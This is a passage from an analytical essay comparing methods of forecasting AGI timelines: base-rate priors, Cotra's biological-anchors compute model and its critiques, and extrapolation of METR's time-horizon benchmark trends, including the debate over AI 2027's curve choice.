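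Their remaining argument extends Laplace's rule to continuous time. Suppose the event is equally likely to happen at any moment, at an unknown rate, and T years have passed without it. If every rate seemed equally likely at the start, averaging over them gives a chance of t/(T + t) that the event happens within t more years. This is the simplest Pareto case and the formula Alexander uses for Lindy's law.

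Under a Pareto distribution, someone who counts from the Dartmouth workshop and thinks the plane is not yet taxiing would give it a 12.5% chance of starting to taxi within ten years, a 50% chance within 70 years, and a 10% chance of taking more than 630 years. A bell curve with the same midpoint and a standard deviation of 25 years gives less than a 1% chance within ten years and a 10% chance of taking more than about 102 years. MIRI therefore concludes that a Pareto distribution should make people put much more emphasis on short-term strategies.

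The median wait also grows with each year that passes without AGI. It was 57 years in 2013 and is 70 years now, thirteen years later. In a comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader describes repeatedly rolling a die with a 1 in 20 chance of winning. The expected wait is twenty rolls before every roll, including the winning one. With a Pareto distribution, the median wait is longest just before the event. A distant median from such a method is therefore poor evidence that AGI won't arrive soon.

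Davidson objects to how the Pareto distribution treats a project's early years. Under it, a project that has failed for one year is as likely to succeed in the next year as a project that has failed for thirty years is to succeed in the next thirty. He thinks the first chance should be much lower, because people know before they begin that ambitious projects are hard. With p = 1/300, his rule is the same formula with T set to 369, as if researchers had failed for 299 years before Dartmouth.

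Fallenstein and Mennen forecast an event that is roughly the arrival of the knowledge the strict thesis requires. People disagree about whether this event has already happened. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental blocker between current methods and AI beyond human level, but LeCun sees one.

### Choosing the clock

Alexander, Davidson, and Fallenstein and Mennen can all be read as using one formula with different values of T.

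| Starting point | T in 2026 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 53% |
| Dartmouth, 1956 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Dartmouth plus 299 imagined years (p = 1/300) | 369 | 2.6% |

The rows are not all forecasts of the same event, since Alexander's is for the arrival of the next idea as big as the transformer. Still, a forecaster with no technical knowledge has little basis for choosing between them.

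Davidson tested several starting dates. With p = 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if the count starts in 2000, when by his estimate a brain's worth of computing first became affordable, and 8.9% if it starts in 1956. It is only 0.2% if the count starts in 5000 BC, which one could defend on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. He argues that those early years should count as small fractions of a trial because technology moved far more slowly in the ancient world. This raises the 5000 BC figure to between 4% and 5%. When p is 1/300 or lower, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 makes little difference.

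Changing what one counts can matter far more. In a comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced Davidson's work, a reader suggests counting people interested in AI timing instead of years. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, most of them live shortly before its arrival, and the typical one is one doubling away from it. If the number doubles every five years, the midpoint of the forecast is five years away. Davidson's calendar-year rule puts it 369 years away. Neither calculation uses any facts about how AI works.

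Another reader of the same *Report* points out that the prior should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate ten-year forecasts. Davidson answers objections of this kind by saying that far-fetched technologies would get different inputs, such as a lower p, an earlier starting date or more weight on being impossible. That is sensible, but it means the forecast depends on some technical judgement, even though it doesn't require a known architecture. He treats AGI more favourably than alchemy partly because most experts think AGI is feasible and because human brains show that general intelligence can exist.

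A harsher comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, goes too far in saying that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and that the whole approach is useless. A p of 1/300 is equivalent to giving AGI, in 1956, an even chance of arriving within 299 years, and Davidson shows that the arithmetic works without referring to trials. The remaining problem is that nobody in 1956 had much reason to choose 299 years over 99 or 999.

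Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, thinks people call this kind of reasoning "the outside view" to give it more authority. He says they use the term for analogies, trend extrapolation, deference to experts and plain intuition, as well as for counting similar cases, and he wants them to name the specific method instead. He argues that the outside view would work much better for understanding an AGI takeoff if there had already been many, so he rejects the claim that we must rely on it because no one has ever seen one.

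He seems right about what the evidence supports. The curriculum expert was recalling teams that had done nearly the same job. Davidson's reference classes are much looser, so the success of the expert's method doesn't transfer to them. Davidson says he would like to see how his method would have done on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. Without a test like that, we have little reason to think the method is calibrated, so it can't refute the strict thesis by itself.

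### What to do with the number

Davidson asks what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they had been isolated since 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. To them, 2023 would be another year without AGI, like 1974. Davidson calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would be left. AI researchers, who had more information than the isolated person, instead moved their forecasts earlier. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

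Ignoring progress can also make a forecast too high. Davidson says his near-term figures probably are, because the systems of 2020 were far from AGI. He excluded this evidence on purpose, to give people a starting point they could adjust. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, used a wider range of evidence in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* and put the chance of AI that transforms the world by 2100 at roughly two-thirds, compared with Davidson's 20% for AGI.

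A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to adjust a base rate in light of the AI systems of 2026. Suppose the starting probability of AGI within ten years is 2.6%, and such systems are twenty times as likely to appear when AGI is within ten years as when it is further off. The probability then rises to 35%. Starting from p = 1/1000 gives 16%, and p = 1/100 gives 54%. The ratio of twenty is only an illustration. Someone like Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a different paradigm, might put it close to one, so beliefs about design affect the forecast here too.

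The same arithmetic is a useful check on confident forecasts. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 1%. Anyone who puts it at 80% needs evidence that is about 370 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Someone who gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving within ten years needs evidence that is about 27 times as likely if it takes longer than that as if it doesn't.

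However, good measurements of progress should count for much more than the starting point. Davidson says there is no point in working out a prior for the next iPhone's release date once Apple has announced it. He says his framework is also less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with transistor counts. His next model, in 2023, was about computing power. Measurements of progress toward AGI are more disputed than transistor counts, but even a rough one has an advantage over a prior whose central guess could reasonably be three times higher or lower.

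## Forecasting from computing power

Engineers have measured computing power for decades, and it has grown fairly steadily for most of that time. A forecaster who knew how much computing power AGI needs could work out a date with a simple calculation. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt at this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report usually called Bio Anchors. She wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy.

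"TAI" stands for transformative AI. Cotra meant a single trained model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the world economy growing by about 30% a year instead of 3%. AGI could arrive without causing growth like that, at least for a while, so her target is not quite the same as AGI. She asked when an AI project might be able to afford the computation to train such a model, so she needed to know how much computation that would take with the methods of 2020.

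### From a brain to a training run

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra started her estimate from the human brain. She measured computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020.

Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a person's brain has performed roughly 10^24 FLOP by age 32. Engineers usually do worse than nature at first, so Cotra allowed a thousand times as much, or 10^27 FLOP. She called this estimate the lifetime anchor.

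The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first one, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with about as much brainpower as a nematode worm, which she put at 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. By her figures, the world's nematodes today together compute slightly more than its people do, which supports using them for the estimate.

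Cotra put most weight on a group of anchors in between, which ask what it would take to train a neural network as powerful as a brain. She set the network's running cost at 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times the brain's, because the architectures of 2020 seemed less refined than the brain. She then looked at how much computation existing networks did with each parameter, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and concluded that hers would have about 3 × 10^14 of them. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training is then

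training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the running cost per second and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs, according to a scaling law fitted to existing models.

H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for a model learning to run a business, because the results of a decision can take that long to appear. The total training computation is proportional to H, and Cotra considered values from one second to several years, so H was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought models with short horizons could already take over more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service calls. But transformative AI might need abilities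 that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years.

An explainer by Epoch AI gives the median for each anchor and the weights.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, with an allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with H up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three networks |
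| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with H up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with H up to 32 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor allows | | 10% |

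The lifetime median is higher than 10^27 FLOP because Cotra also ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything below 10^27. In 2019 DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP for around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a run of that size were nearly enough, some company would already have built a transformative model.

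The last row gives her probability that even repeating all of evolution's computation with 2020 methods would fail. She thought someone could defend 25% here, but not 50%. She estimated that training AlphaStar took less computation than evolution used in a second, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the first jellyfish.

### When somebody could pay for it

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP, which for the United States would now be about $300 billion. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year from 2025 on.

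Combining the two halves gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she shared the draft, she warned that the estimates were still very much in flux. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, according to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026).

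The method uses some knowledge of design, but only at the level of the paradigm, and it does not use scores on cognitive benchmarks. Cotra based her estimates of parameter count and data requirements on the neural networks of 2020. She did not assume that the first transformative model would look like them, and she counted an anchor as correct if any training run succeeded with about the amount of computation it specified. She thought the method was too optimistic about the next few years because it left out regulation, data shortages and other obstacles, and too pessimistic about the distant future because researchers would probably have found another route by then.

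### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy. He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made a similar calculation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec studied the retina, the part of the brain scientists understood best, and estimated that a whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds and expected supercomputers to match the brain, and AI to follow, around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so his hardware forecast was almost exactly right, but it did not help him predict when AI would arrive.

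Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power. He illustrates the problem with a joke law: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if aliens confirmed this law, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

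Later forecasters tried to repair Moravec's estimate by counting something else. Around 2006 somebody added up the computation in all the brains of evolutionary history and got roughly 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky dismissed this as far too high. He didn't know that gradient descent would turn out to need less computation, but he was sure that people would find something better than blind search. In his view, Cotra repeated the mistake with another quantity. In 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it. Huge separate training phases became normal only after deep learning took over, so Moravec had little reason to count the computation used in training, though that may seem the obvious choice now. Another change of paradigm might make Cotra's quantity look just as arbitrary.

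Yudkowsky's best-known example is about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about it.

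Karnofsky did not accept the parallel. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on wattage if AI performance had improved steadily with power use, and if machines had started to recognise images and speech as their power use approached the brain's. Something like this happened with computation. Cotra also had scaling laws to work with, which Moravec did not. But scaling laws don't show how far along the curve AGI lies, and she still relied on comparisons with the brain to estimate that. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to her estimate of how much computation AGI needs, even if it doesn't apply to the trend of performance improving with computation.

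### A bound instead of a date

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but still thought it very useful. He took Cotra's result as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. He reasoned that training one gigantic model with roughly today's methods is a crude and expensive way to build it, but if that would work, somebody will probably do it once it is affordable, unless somebody has already found a cheaper way. A new paradigm could then only bring the date forward. This argument doesn't require knowing which design will succeed, only that one wasteful design would be good enough.

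Yudkowsky had anticipated this. In the dialogue, his imaginary opponents ask whether their calculation gives at least a soft upper bound, and he answers that they are assuming their architecture can produce human intelligence at all. If it can't, the calculation doesn't limit how late AGI could arrive. He suspected that it couldn't, and expected the exact GPT architecture to stop improving not far above the level of GPT-3 if developers scaled it up to the size of a brain using the training methods of the time. Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT architecture probably wouldn't work, but thought that something fairly close to it probably would, given decades of improvements.

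Even the bound therefore depends on a belief about architecture, though a much vaguer one than the strict thesis requires. So far the evidence favours Karnofsky's belief. Alexander says in his retrospective that the scaling laws have mostly held. The one relevant break he identifies in the trends since 2020 came in 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering.

This is not a clean test, because nobody has trained a brain-sized copy of GPT-3, and developers have since changed much about how they build models. Many large models now use mixture-of-experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of input. Yudkowsky had named this technique as a fairly small change that could make Cotra's figures wrong, although he didn't expect it to succeed.

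The idea of a bound also exposes a tension in Yudkowsky's criticism, because he wants to say both that Cotra's estimate is uninformative and that it is predictably too late. If her route to AGI works, new ideas can only make AGI arrive sooner, so her date is too late. If it doesn't work, AGI might need far more computing power than she thought, and nobody can tell whether her date is too early or too late. Yudkowsky has imaginary opponents raise this objection, and he concedes that there is "some justice to that". He then separates the two claims, saying that the biological estimate reveals very little about the date and that he has other reasons for expecting AGI sooner.

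If the result is treated as an upper bound, a date of about 2050 is no evidence against AGI arriving in 2030. Karnofsky accepted this, and said that people who expect AGI soon for other reasons will find no argument in Bio Anchors for changing their minds.

### Checking the growth rates

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy built on Bio Anchors. He assumed that developers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm. As an illustration, he suggested that one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. He also modeled AI systems speeding up AI research as they improve, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

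Two years later John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, and most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's. He compared their inputs with estimates from Epoch AI, which had data for 2020 to 2025 and information about what AI companies planned to do next. As Alexander summarises the results, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They ignored the possibility that developers might train each model for longer. Their worst mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch's figure was 200%, which means that efficiency tripled each year.

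Epoch also found that the physical computation used in training grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of about 10.7 times a year. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, one FLOP in 2025 could do as much as about 240 in 2020, rather than ten. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date for AGI of about 2030.

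Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected growth of 3.6 times a year. This is probably a slip, because in his own breakdown 3.6 is Epoch's figure for physical computation alone. The arithmetic also suggests a slip. Alexander says Cotra's model had to cover twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. The number of years this takes is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

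| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.46 times (Cotra's inputs) | 30.7 | 2051 |
| 3.6 times (the figure Alexander gives) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times (Epoch's estimate) | 11.7 | 2032 |

The calculation gives a date within a year of Cotra's median when it uses her inputs, and about ten years earlier with 3.6. It is rough because it omits the early jump in spending that she expected and the limits she put on the trends. Davidson's corrected model probably gives a slightly earlier date than the last row because it includes AI's help with research.

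The choice of anchor also matters less when effective compute grows faster. At 2.46 times a year, effective compute reaches the lifetime median in 2033 and the evolution median in 2066. At 10.7 times a year, it reaches them in 2025 and 2037, so a difference of thirteen orders of magnitude between the biological anchors shifts the date by only about thirteen years. Alexander adds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the model's estimates.

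### How the algorithm figure went wrong

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. The most efficient needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. On average, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months.

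Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, which many researchers had worked directly to improve. Nobody could do the same for a transformative model, because nobody had one to measure. She acknowledged that this was uncertain, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component and that some readers would want to adjust the figure in the other direction.

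If she had used the study's 16 months unchanged, the calculation above would have given 2044 instead of 2051. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about a third of the 19-year gap between her date and the corrected one. The study's rate was also too slow for frontier models. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while harder tasks left much more room for improvement.

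Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. The rough calculation suggests a somewhat smaller improvement. Using Epoch's figure for algorithms and Cotra's figures for everything else gives 2036, while using her figure for algorithms and Epoch's for physical computation gives 2038. Algorithms therefore account for slightly more than half of the error, or more if one credits Cotra with the early jump in spending.

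Some critics had seen the weakness beforehand. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two parameters, and noted in passing that the algorithm figure had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought. He also said she was overconfident because she had treated growth rates as fixed numbers. This criticism seems right, and it bears on the precision thesis. Someone in 2020 who thought effective compute might grow between twofold and tenfold a year would have got dates from 2060 to 2032, even if they had known exactly how much computation AGI needs. Cotra's distribution was wide, but almost entirely because of her uncertainty about the brain.

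Cotra still gave an 8% chance to the years before 2030. Davidson's calendar-year rule, applied in 2020 with his preferred first-trial probability, gives AGI a 2.7% chance by 2030. If AGI arrives by then, Cotra's logarithmic score will be about −2.5 and Davidson's about −3.6, ignoring the difference between their targets. That would be some evidence that measuring computation works better than counting years, even when one input is badly wrong.

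### Does a better growth rate replace knowledge of the design?

The input that failed was the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, which Yudkowsky had said forecasters couldn't graph. He had also tested Cotra's figure for it against history. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, then someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the Go program that reached professional level about ten years later, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation. Yudkowsky found this unbelievable because researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers. Someone who knew this history could therefore see, without new measurements, that Cotra's estimated rate of progress was too low. This is the best support that Bio Anchors gives to the view that forecasters need to know about design.

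But correcting the figure did not require knowledge of any future design. Epoch's threefold rate measures how much less computation a given result takes each year, whatever improvements are responsible. If Cotra had had that number in 2020, she would have got a date in the 2030s without having heard of models that compute for longer before answering, or of any other later technique. The check on Bio Anchors therefore counts against the strict thesis as it applies to architecture. It is much weaker evidence that forecasters can ignore measured performance, because measuring how much computation a better algorithm saves requires holding performance fixed.

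The argument so far mostly depends on the corrected date being right, and nobody has tested it, because AGI has not arrived by any agreed standard. Alexander considers the old median implausible because most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes". Agreement with current opinions is weak confirmation, since the people who hold them have seen the same growth rates. Someone who takes Cotra's target literally, with the world economy growing by 30% a year, could still defend a date around 2050.

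Crox's comparison tested about five years of inputs, but not the twelve orders of magnitude, which still rest on the comparison with the brain. That part may become testable fairly soon. Growth of 10.7 times a year since GPT-3 would put the largest training runs of late 2026 at about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. This is already past the lifetime median, and it would reach the short-horizon median around 2029 and the long-horizon one around 2034. Developers may not keep up that pace, because spending on a single run can't outgrow the economy for long. If they do, they will have passed the median of every anchor in Cotra's table by 2040. If there is still no AGI by then, only the 10% she set aside for "none of these" will look about right.

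## Forecasting from trends in measured performance

Cotra could measure how much computing power developers had, but not how much AGI would need, so she had to use the brain to estimate it. A forecaster can skip that step by measuring what AI systems can do and extending the trend, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings. On this view, a forecaster needs to know how well AI systems perform, but not how they are designed. If scores have risen steadily for years while researchers kept changing how they build AI, the scores may well keep rising through changes that nobody has thought of yet.

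The method needs a scale on which scores can keep rising. Chess ratings have no maximum, but most benchmarks do. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a scale with a longer range. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

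### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded.

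METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do most of these tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these people know less about each task than an employee who works with the same code every day. A "two-hour task" is one a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code might need much less.

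METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten hours to twenty.

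Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies that b is about 0.6. On the curve, its chance of success is then 60% on a six-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour one. These chances are averages over different tasks. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours.

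Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

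The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

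Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the 228 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR prefers an exponential curve because straight lines and hyperbolas fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. An S-shaped curve would allow for a ceiling, but its early part looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

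### From 16 hours to a working month

A working year of 2,000 hours makes a working month of about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, so the wait is 3.4 times the doubling time.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, spring 2026 | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
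| 70 minutes at 80% success, February 2026 | 7.2 | 21 months | 29 months | 50 months |

The first row puts month-long tasks between early 2027 and spring 2028, and the second between late 2027 and spring 2030. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI completes multiweek software projects by itself, planners should treat that as a reason to revise scenarios with longer timelines.

None of these dates is a forecast for AGI, though. Russell and Norvig were extrapolating ratings, and their target, the world champion's rating, was on the same scale. But nobody knows what time horizon an AGI would have, and a system could do a month of programming and still be unable to run a meeting. To get from software to the whole range of cognitive tasks, a forecaster needs a further argument that the time-horizon data can't supply. One such argument might be that a system able to do a month of programming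 would automate most AI research.

### Where the line starts

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, running from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The two ends are 3.5 doublings apart, slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. At four months per doubling, uncertainty about where a model is today can therefore move the forecast by more than a year.

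More tasks would help but are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. By the time METR has paid for those tasks, they may be too easy to measure the limits of the latest models.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks most of the changes in individual horizons came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, not from the new software it used to run the tests.

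The trend in time horizons seems more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the slope would be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

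### Half the time, or four times in five

An employer who has to check every result may not gain much from a system that fails half the time. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so a forecaster who cares about reliability can use the same slope from a lower starting point. The second row of the extrapolation uses this lower starting point, which adds between 11 and 26 months.

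The newest models in Metavert's table fit this less well. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. The intervals are wide enough that the difference could be chance. If it isn't, models are starting to succeed occasionally at very long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones, and the dates in the second row are too early.

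METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would be more useful for many jobs. Estimating one would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. METR says the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks. So even a perfectly measured trend may describe only a small, well-defined part of what AGI has to do.

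METR's best reply is that other kinds of work show the same pattern. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks from other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though much of the data was less robust. If AI's time horizon on real work is shorter than on METR's tasks by a constant factor, the forecast needs only a fixed delay. If the gap keeps growing, no fixed delay would correct the date.

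OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to those figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. On METR's original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in early 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 2.3 hours that August. Horizons on OpenAI's real work therefore lagged those on METR's tasks by about 13 months in March and 14 months in October, a delay that looks nearly constant.

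The same calculation is less encouraging about reliability, since the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. The calculation is a crude fit to two data points per month, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported. But the result is consistent with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the technology writer Ramez Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. He concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

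Averages like these also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A forecaster can't extend a trend from a score of zero, so if AGI depends on abilities of that kind, steady improvement in coding may not show when they will appear.

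### How curved is the curve?

A forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, extended the trend in METR's 80% horizon to the level of a "superhuman coder". It gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model's code and found that this curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction a less, all the doublings together take

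T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T/a

With the model's central values, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings then fits into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by that point, whatever its starting value. Someone who changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median date of 2035. The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10%, although using 5% would have lengthened the 45 months to 90.

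The forecasters had given reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards. Going from one-month projects to two-month ones may require fewer new skills than going from one-day projects to two-day ones. They also expected AI to speed up its own development, but titotal pointed out that the model already included this separately. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms, added uncertainty about the 10%, and published a version with a median of 2030.

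Titotal also drew six curves that a modeller could defend with METR's data, some of which ignored the early points. Their predicted arrival dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The warning is fair, but the choice of curve matters more when the target is further away. If the time horizon starts at 16 hours and every doubling takes four months, it reaches a working month in 14 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, it gets there in 12. For ten years of work, Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, the figures are 41 months and 26. His co-forecaster had set the threshold at a month and a half of work, which is 80 times shorter and so depends less on the choice of curve.

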